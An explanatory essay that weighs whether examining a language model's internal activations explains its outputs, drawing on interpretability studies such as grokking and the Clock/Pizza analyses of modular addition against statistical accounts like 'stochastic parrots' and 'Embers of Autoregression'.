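# Does inspecting a language model's internal activations explain its behaviour, or is it enough to treat it as a statistical text generator?

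## How a language model produces text, and what can be observed inside it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Given "The capital of France is", almost any current model will continue with "Paris". Some researchers explain this by pointing to the model's training text, in which "Paris" usually comes next, and others by pointing to the computation inside the model that produces "Paris" from those five words.

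In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) explained a model's answers by its training text. In Shanahan's account, a person who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the vast public body of English text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply. Some readers took this to mean that a chatbot is nothing but a next-word predictor. Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, saying that the earlier paper was about when to use words such as "believes" and took no position on what these systems fundamentally are.

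Looking inside the model gives a quite different answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) summarises an influential account that Mor Geva and colleagues gave in 2023 for prompts like the one about France. The model first adds stored facts about France to its internal representation of the word "France". It then passes the information that the prompt concerns a capital to the last word, where it extracts "Paris".

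### From prompt to next token

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists three open models with vocabularies of roughly 128,000 to 150,000 tokens. Our prompt might become five tokens, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of this list as hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

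These vectors then go through a stack of layers. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. The design of the layers is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part, and neither of them replaces the vector at a token position. Each takes the vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it out as a sum, which in simplified form (and without a rescaling step that they also leave out) is

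final vector = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h₀ is the vector at the start, a₁ is what the attention part of layer 1 added, m₁ is what its feed-forward part added, and so on up to the last layer, L. Because these terms are summed, a researcher can remove one and see what difference that makes.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention part has several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "is", a head compares a vector derived from "is" (the query) with a vector derived from each token so far, including "is" itself (the keys). It gives each token a weight, with larger weights for better matches, and the weights add up to one. The head then mixes information from all these positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream at "is".

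Elhage and colleagues show how much this matters by working through a transformer with no layers. It can use only the current token, so at best it can reproduce the statistics of word pairs, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". It would make the same prediction after our prompt as after any other text that ends in "is". With even one attention layer, a head at "is" can use information from "France" to raise the score of "Paris".

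The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a simple function to each number in it (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Researchers in this field usually call the numbers in the longer vector neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a feed-forward layer to a switchboard that connects one piece of information to others associated with it, and attributes most factual recall to these layers. On that account, "France" picks up what the model has stored about France mainly in the feed-forward layers.

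After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position. It multiplies this vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0:

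| Candidate | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| located | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three would leave them unchanged. If some layer had added slightly more to the residual stream, raising the score for "Paris" from 2 to 3, the probability of "Paris" would have risen from 0.67 to 0.84. No candidate gets a probability of exactly zero.

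The program still has to choose a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it samples, "a" will come up about nine times in a hundred. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Shanahan points out that, strictly speaking, the model is only the function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities. A chatbot is a larger program that runs this function in loops for sampling and for taking turns with a user. When a program samples, its choice of token depends partly on a random number, so an explanation of the model can hope to account only for the probabilities, such as the 0.67 or the 0.09.

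### Weights, activations and training

These computations involve two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of the matrices. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every prompt, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. The activations are the numbers the model computes for each prompt using its weights, including every vector in the residual stream and every neuron. In a model with 30 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers, our five-token prompt produces 600,000 activations in the residual stream alone, counting one vector per token per layer.

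Anyone who has the weights can record and change all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Outsiders who use a commercial model over the internet can usually see only text. They can still study the model's behaviour by giving it a finite set of inputs and examining the outputs, which is called behavioural or black-box study. The article compares this approach to behavioural psychology, and work on internals to neuroscience.

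The weights start out random. In pretraining, the model gets a piece of text and predicts the next token, and a separate algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the right token slightly more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, the error is 0.41 if the text went on with "Paris" and 2.41 if it went on with "a", so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The three open models in *Structure Over Scale* trained on about 15 trillion to 36 trillion tokens.

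Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. It will act as a rudimentary assistant if the document looks like a conversation with one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2021 method that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Developers now also train the base model to be an assistant. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" for this purpose. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a fully open model, pretraining and two further stages complete the base model, and three more stages follow. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training, but on examples of good responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning,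 the model generates its own responses, and training adjusts the weights to make those that score well more probable.

Both sides of the dispute appeal to this history. For Shanahan, later training leaves a model of the distribution of tokens in human language that is "slightly skewed". A base model asked about a politician whom half the public adores and half detests may produce praise or abuse with equal probability; after training on the preferences of human raters, it may offer "a well-known politician". The model is now, in effect, predicting which likely words the raters would approve of. Marks and colleagues also hold that an assistant is still a predictive model underneath, but they emphasise what accurate prediction requires. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something that does the job of the multiplication algorithm. The training objective rewards the right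 digits however the model arrives at them.

### Why the numbers are not yet an explanation

For any model whose weights are public, every multiplication and addition that gave "Paris" its probability can be listed in order. That list is in one sense a complete causal account, but it runs to billions of operations, and nobody could use it to predict what the model will do with the next prompt. As Quanta Magazine puts it, "All these numbers don't add up to an explanation". Trott, in an introduction to research on model internals, argues that access to the weights may be necessary for understanding a model but is not sufficient. For Trott, understanding means knowing how the system behaves in different contexts and how its components produce that behaviour.

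Nothing indicates what a given number inside the model stands for. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the space containing the residual stream's vectors, adjust every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs, even though the individual numbers in the residual stream would all have changed. So nothing in the design makes, say, the 512th number in the vector at "France" mean anything by itself, and any meaning probably lies in patterns across many numbers. Neurons in the feed-forward layers seem more likely to have individual meanings, since the model applies its simple function to each one separately, but Barez and colleagues report that a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

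### Prediction, cause and control

The claim that activations are informative about a model's behaviour can mean at least three things: that they help predict outputs on new inputs, that they help identify what caused a particular output, or that they make it possible to change outputs in a chosen way. These are easy to confuse, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

People can often predict a model's output without inspecting its internals, as anyone who knows some geography can with "Paris". Prediction is harder for inputs unlike those on which the model has been tested. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that research on internals should judge its progress partly by how well it predicts behaviour on such inputs, a measure it has rarely used. The study trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses and used their internals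 as clues to the rule each had learned, without assuming that they caused the models' behaviour. It also found that the effect of disabling a component on familiar kinds of input was only weakly correlated with the effect on unfamiliar kinds. If that holds for larger models, even a well-tested causal finding may be a poor guide to behaviour in new conditions.

Identifying a cause takes an intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation during a forward pass and checks whether the output changes. Niwa and colleagues did this with facts that depend on the year, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's football club, which was Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the year, copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject's name from one run into the other, and measured the scores of the candidate answers. In all four models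 tested, the score for the copied year's answer rose, the score for the prompt year's answer fell, and the scores for other years' answers hardly changed. This is good evidence that the vector carries information about the right answer for the year in its original prompt, but the experiment covered only models with seven to eight billion weights and facts they already got right. Interventions can also miss a cause because, as Quanta Magazine notes, when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function.

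Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that where a fact seemed to be stored in a model had almost no bearing on where an edit to it would work. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Separately, they used an editing method that alters the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At the method's default layer, the correlation between location and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the information about location raised that to 94.8%.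 The average success score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last.

So a finding about what causes a model's behaviour can be correct and still be little help in controlling that behaviour. Control without knowledge of the causes is more familiar. People routinely change what models say by fine-tuning them, and they need not know which internal computation they have altered.

There are three views on whether explaining a language model's behaviour requires inspecting its internals. On the statistical view, the model's training text, training objective and prompt explain its outputs well enough on their own. On the mechanistic view, explaining an output requires identifying the internal computation that produced it. On the instrumental view, internals are worth reading where they answer a question better than outputs do. Barez and colleagues find a version of the division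 between the last two views among researchers who work on internals. Some want a complete causal understanding of the model, while others will settle for tools that monitor or steer it.

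## The case for explaining outputs by training text and objective

Much of the statistical view's vocabulary comes from two papers that the computational linguist Emily Bender co-wrote in 2020 and 2021. People on both sides of the dispute now cite them as explanations of why a model produces one word rather than another, which neither paper was meant to provide.

### Form, meaning and parrots

Bender wrote the first paper with Alexander Koller, also a computational linguist. Weil calls it "the octopus paper" in a magazine profile of Bender. Bender and Koller argued that a system that learns from form alone cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to communicate.

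In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen the islands or anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't give any useful advice.

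The other paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and colleagues, was mostly about risks. In a later talk, Bender (2025) lists these as the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, badly documented training data full of dominant viewpoints, and generated text that misleads people or reproduces oppression. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the paper's definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how probable the combinations are and without any reference to meaning. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that this criticism is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the criticism clearly.

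The definition includes a claim that research can check, that models produce text by joining pieces of training text according to how often such pieces go together. It also includes a claim about meaning, that nothing inside the model connects its words to the world. Measuring activations could not by itself refute the claim about meaning, because on Bender and Koller's argument, a pattern that responds to "France" would be one more thing the model had learned from form. The claim about meaning also does little to explain outputs, since it gives no reason why the model continues with "Paris" and not "Lyon".

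Bender's recent work is mostly about how people talk about these systems. In an August 2025 interview about the parrot metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless metaphors and humanising language can hide harms. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender lists the "computational metaphor", the habit of describing minds as computers and computers as minds, among the ways in which AI research dehumanises people. These arguments are grounds for objecting when researchers call an activation a "thought", but they leave open whether the activation helps to explain the output.

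### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the statistical view testable in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it. They predict where a system will do well and badly by asking what problem it developed to solve, a method they call teleological and borrow from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and has to find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden seeds. A biologist could predict that difference from the birds' feeding habits, without examining their brains.

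Language models are trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues inferred from this that models would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that with a shift of 13 "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has one right answer, and the same simple procedure decodes all of them.

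They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". To make less probable versions, they replaced some words with unlikely ones that still fitted the grammar ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled the words of these versions to make very improbable ones ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They encoded all three sets by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, to decode them. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

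The reasoning behind the prediction uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the output accounts for the coded message. The second is how probable the output is as text, whatever the message. If the model could decode perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer but the right one, and the second would make no difference. If it decodes imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the second factor affects which is most likely. Suppose the last word of the message is "bjy", which decodes to "owl", and the model is slightly unsure of the final letter. To use invented numbers, the first factor might be 0.8 for "owl" and 0.2 for "own", while "own" is a hundred times more probable after "a bridge of their". The products are then in the ratio 0.8 to 20, so "own" gets about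 96% of the total.

GPT-4 made this mistake. McCoy and colleagues had changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling, and both models restored the likely word more often than they gave the right one. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about the need to "collaborate with otters", it wrote "others". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode at all, GPT-4 favoured probable text even more strongly, and it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

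The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. The most common shifts in web text are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other uncommon shift. A system following the general procedure would be unlikely to succeed with shifts of 1 and 3 but fail with 2. Sorting gave a cleaner comparison because it included a case where the theory predicted no difference. The counts below are mentions in C4, a large public collection of web text.

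| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical order | 95,942 | 76% | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 15% | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending order | 21,562 | 66% | 82% |
| Numbers, descending order | 31,378 | 58% | 80% |

This is good work because McCoy and colleagues predicted which inputs would cause errors before running them, which research on internals often fails to do. Their evidence on answers is stronger than their evidence on tasks. They varied the probability of the answer directly while keeping the task the same, but they had to estimate how often each task appeared in training from C4 and similar collections, since OpenAI does not publish its training text. One result did not fit the estimates. A cipher shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that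 GPT-4's training text may differ from C4, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Explaining outputs by training text requires access to that text, which for most commercial models is as inaccessible as the weights.

McCoy and colleagues say that some things are harder for language models than others, not that models are incapable of them. They do not expect the training task to account for every property of a model. In a footnote, they add that a model's errors will look like those of a system that computes the two factors in the formula, but they do not claim that the model actually computes them.

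These figures are from 2023. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before its answer. On the same cipher, o1 got 92% right for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but only when the tasks were easy. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, o1 again did better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used more tokens on some rare tasks that it got right. For instance, it used far more tokens to join the second letters of a list of words (99.9% accuracy) than to join the first letters (100%).

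Under the teleological approach, one should expect that mixture from a system with two kinds of training, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis must include every objective that shaped the model. They also offer two explanations of why the old pattern persisted in o1. Probability may affect the words of the chain of thought as the model writes them, or it may affect which of several possible chains the model settles on. Their experiments could not distinguish between these explanations because OpenAI showed users only the length of the chain. The training objective therefore predicted the effect but did not show at which stage it arose. Developers have since replaced o1 several times, so its score of 47% does not indicate what a model from late 2026 would score.

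### Matching a model with counts from its training text

*Embers of Autoregression* predicts which answers a model will have difficulty producing. A more ambitious test of the statistical view is to reproduce a model's predictions from counts of token sequences in its training text. Nguyen (2024) tried this in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, using small models whose training text was fully available.

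An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the oldest kind of language model simply counts them. To predict what follows "the tired dog", it finds every place in the training text where those three words occur and counts the words that come next. Nguyen's rules are a more flexible version. For each recent token, a rule can keep it, drop it or treat it as a wildcard. One rule looks up what followed "the tired dog", another drops "tired" and looks up what followed "the dog", and a third looks up what followed "the", any word at all, and "dog". In each case

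probability of a token = (times the token followed the pattern) ÷ (times the pattern occurred with any token after it)

If the pattern "the", then any word, then "dog" occurred 200 times and "slept" came next in 10 of them, a rule based on this pattern would give "slept" a probability of 5%. There are 378 different rules that use up to seven tokens of context.

Nguyen's main model had 160 million weights and was trained on 480 million tokens of simple children's stories. For each prediction on 100 new stories, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the two had the same top token. After "Roxy loved to", for example, the model and a rule based on the pattern of a full stop, any word, and "loved to" both ranked "play" first, although the story continued with "climb". The top tokens matched 30% of the time with one token of context and 78% with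 seven, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

The 79% agreement doesn't measure how well the rules predict the model's output in advance, because Nguyen chose the best of the 378 rules for each prediction after seeing what the model had produced. With so many rules to choose from, some of the agreement must come from the choosing. Nguyen's baseline gives a fairer figure for prediction. It is a single fixed rule that always uses the longest run of recent tokens (up to seven) that also occurs in the training text, and it agreed with the model 56.7% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation. Although the predictions may have a simple form, the rules don't show why one rule fits in one context and another rule in a different context.

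Even the closest rule often picked a different top token from the model's. In the same story, at the start of a sentence beginning "She", the closest rule gave "climb" and the model gave "would". Nguyen also found that, during training, the models' predictions first moved closer to rules with four or fewer tokens of context and later moved away from them, while continuing to approach rules with six or seven. Where five training runs on the same stories in different orders gave similar predictions, some rule usually fitted well, even for rare contexts, which does link the outputs to the training text. Still, Nguyen considers it clear that leading models go far beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a rhyming thirty-line poem about mathematics. Rules over categories of words could perhaps replace rules over particular words, but nobody has written them down.

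It would also be a mistake to conclude that a transformer is really an n-gram counter. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that a transformer can in principle represent any n-gram model, but in its experiments plain counting learned n-gram models with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities better than transformers did. So a resemblance between a transformer's output and the result of counting is weak evidence about how the transformer produced that output.

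### Explanations that start from the world

Some critics of research on internals think even the training text is too narrow a place to look, because the world that produced the text shapes a model's behaviour. To understand what a king is, they argue, one would study farmers, the bandits who raid them and the protection a ruler offers, rather than a particular king's molecules, which carry only faint traces of his position. Text contains fragments ("shards") of the world, and training imprints them on the network. Nothing makes the imprints gather in one place, so a researcher who searches the weights or activations for them will mostly find scraps. The critics would rather study the data, how different companies' training changes their models' character, or how models behave as parts of larger systems.

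This argument is partly right. Any explanation of why a model writes about kings as it does must eventually mention history and the people who wrote about it. But being spread out is a weak reason for something not to be worth studying. Meaning in these models probably lies in patterns across many numbers anyway, as the earlier example of rotating the residual stream showed, and researchers look for such patterns. Activations also differ from weights in this respect. If many later steps in a computation depend on whether a passage concerns a king, it is more efficient for the model to work this out once and reuse the result, so training may favour a single reusable pattern over many partial copies.

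The critics reply that any such pattern represents talk about kings, not kings themselves. That distinction may matter a great deal for Bender and Koller's question about meaning, but a pattern that tracks talk about kings is what we need to explain why a model wrote a particular sentence. One of the critics' own proposals, to group training examples by how each would change the network, requires access to all the weights. It would also require enormous computing resources, because the record of changes for each example is as large as the network itself.

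The stronger part of the argument is that even a complete account of one forward pass would leave out part of the computation. A chatbot feeds each token back into the model, and an agent also acts on files and websites that change in response.

### Newport on whether internal findings are news

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, objects to research on internals for a different reason. In July 2026 Anthropic published a report on patterns it had found in its Claude models with the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation tends to make the model say. Newport called the report good research that most people had no reason to care about, in a podcast episode transcribed in StationLM's *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?* (2026).

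Newport compares a language model to a row of long tables where scholars sit. The prompt passes from table to table, and the scholars at each one read the notes in the margins and add their own. The notes at the last table determine which of the grammatically possible words comes next. If a sentence asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, one layer adds the note "Mars", another adds that the answer must be a colour, and the model outputs "red". When the researchers replaced the pattern for Mars with the pattern for Earth, the model answered "blue". In Newport's view, everyone had always understood such networks to work this way, and Newport had published the same picture in *The New Yorker* in 2023. Newport also quotes a University of Illinois professor who said researchers had been exploring the idea since 2022. Anthropic remarked that nobody programmed these patterns and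 that they emerged in training, but Newport points out that the same is true of everything a neural network learns.

None of this supports the statistical view, because Newport accepts that models build internal descriptions of what a prompt is about and that changing a description changes the output. Newport's complaint is that this was already known and that Anthropic's language made it sound uncanny. Newport's earlier essay, *When it Comes to AI*, even argues for examining how models work internally. It contrasts a journalist who asked how models work with a podcast guest who watched their behaviour and made up a story to fit, which Newport compares to explaining lightning by angry gods.

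Newport's point about novelty is fair for the general picture, since anyone who knew how transformers work would have expected the layers to build up some description of the planet. But that expectation doesn't settle which descriptions a model forms on a given prompt, where it forms them, or which ones the answer depends on. In the same episode, Newport suggests that knowledge of which words are grammatical sits mainly in the last layer, then adds that we don't know. Finding out would require looking inside the model.

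### A training objective does not fix a method

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that the statistical view confuses the process that trains a system with the methods the system learns. He compares a model's training to human evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction, although people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. Evolution also gave people brains that, according to a theory called predictive coding, learn by constantly predicting what they will sense next. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still adding. Alexander thinks a model that learned by predicting tokens may likewise end up with methods that look nothing like a table of word frequencies. He cites a study of how a Claude model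 decides where to break a line of text, which found that the model compares positions along curves in a six-dimensional space.

The comparison with the brain relies on a theory that neuroscientists still debate, but Alexander's objection does not depend on it. The training objective rewards the right output without specifying how the model should produce it, as with the digits of 347 × 28 in the example from Marks and colleagues. So we can't conclude that nothing inside a model does arithmetic just because it was trained only to predict words.

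McCoy and colleagues do not make this mistake. In their own evolutionary comparison, people get back pain partly because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. This explains the pain quite well without implying that the patient walks on four legs. Alexander accepts that a model's strengths and weaknesses come from its training history. The statistical view can explain why errors fall where they do, and sometimes predict them, but it cannot explain how GPT-4 decoded the half of the ordinary sentences that it got right.

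### What new proofs rule out

In 2026 AI systems proved several mathematical statements that had been open for decades. No text contained a proof of these statements, so the systems cannot have copied one. This rules out the crudest reading of "stochastic parrot", that a model can only return stored text, perhaps with small changes.

More careful versions of the view survive, but their defenders have to claim less. A proof consists largely of familiar phrases and standard steps, so rules like Nguyen's might well match most of its tokens. But those rules don't explain how the model chose which familiar step to take next over many pages, and those choices are what make the text a proof. A defender can answer that the training text includes a great deal of mathematics, that reinforcement learning rewarded correct reasoning, and that the model generalised from both. This is very likely true,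 and it makes the model's ability to find a proof less surprising. But it doesn't explain how the model generalised, so it gives little idea of how the model found this particular proof.

The proofs are not conclusive evidence for the mechanistic view either. A system might find a proof by recombining known techniques, by making a huge number of attempts and discarding the failures, by forming a new internal representation of the problem, or by all three. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so it would accept the same proof however the system found it.

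An August 2026 interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* covers both recent AI-assisted mathematics and Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans was reacting to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Investigators discovered this by studying only his behaviour. They had people ask questions without knowing the answers themselves, and Hans began to fail. The test worked because the two explanations, arithmetic and watching the questioner, predicted different behaviour in a situation the investigators could arrange.

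## The case that outputs alone leave the explanation open

The people who investigated Clever Hans had a test that separated their two explanations. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine for which conversation would provide no such test. For anything one might say to the machine, a stored table lists what a particular person would answer, and the machine replies by looking it up. In any conversation the table covers, the machine's outputs match the person's, although it never works anything out.

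Nobody could build this machine, because a table covering every 20-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's point was about logic, and it applies to smaller cases. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that a lookup table can reproduce any finite function that a system computes in some cleverer way. For example, a printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 contains the same answers that a person who can multiply would give, but it has no entry for 13 × 12.

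The mechanistic view relies on what philosophers call underdetermination, which occurs when a rival explanation fits the evidence equally well. A behavioural study tests a finite set of prompts, and many internal procedures could give the same outputs on all of them but different outputs on an untested prompt. Researchers can choose a prompt that distinguishes between the procedures, such as 13 × 12, if they know what the rival procedures are and where they would disagree. With a language model they usually know neither, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

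### Adding on a circle

Small networks trained on arithmetic provide a real example. Adding two numbers modulo n means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by n, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions for training.

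The network soon got every training question right but still did badly on questions it hadn't been trained on, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who tested the network only on its training questions would have found perfect accuracy both before and after the change.

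Nanda and colleagues worked out what the later network was doing from its weights and activations. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, and stores the point as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network then adds the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

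cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90° (cosine 0, sine 1). The angle-addition identities give their sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or one o'clock. No division is needed to remove the extra full turn, because 390° and 30° have the same sine and cosine.

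Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

score of c = sum, over several frequencies, of cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. A single circle would be imprecise because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains, the neighbours of the right answer also get high scores. The network relied on five frequencies. Take 100 + 50, which is 150 and leaves 37. On a circle with frequency 1, the wrong answer 38 would get a cosine of 0.998. With the network's own frequencies, and giving each the same weight for simplicity, 38 does much worse:

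| Frequency k | Cosine for 37 | Cosine for 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's real scores. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything except those five made it perform slightly better.

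They also found that the network built this procedure between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while its error on both training and test questions stayed flat, so tracking those errors alone would not have revealed the change. Nanda and colleagues detected it by deleting the five frequencies from the network's scores on training questions, which hurt performance more and more as training went on. Those scores are outputs, which weakens this result as evidence for inspecting internals. There were so few possible questions that a researcher could have tabulated every score and perhaps found the pattern without opening the network. But the five frequencies stood out in the weights, and nobody can tabulate a language model's scores for every prompt.

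### The Clock and the Pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that networks could add modulo 59 with perfect accuracy in two different ways. They called the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock, and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also starts with two points on a circle, but it averages them, which gives a point somewhere inside. For any given sum, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which "slice" the midpoint is in. For each frequency, the scores are:

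Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On the 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The second score is lower because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart.

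Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in a network whose attention weights they fixed to be equal, and the Clock in one with ordinary attention. When they isolated a single circle in the first network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. Both networks used several circles, which compensated for inputs that others handled poorly. When they cut each network down to three circles, the Clock network kept 100% accuracy but the Pizza network fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed at particular differences between the two numbers, as the formula predicts.

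This example is now in doubt, though it looked ideal for the mechanistic view because the two networks behaved alike until someone damaged them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are variants of one abstract procedure, similar to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10, because only 10 is in both sets of candidates. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so on this account the networks do something looser. The neurons for each frequency pick out a set of answers close to the right one on their own circle, and the network chooses the right answer because every set contains it.

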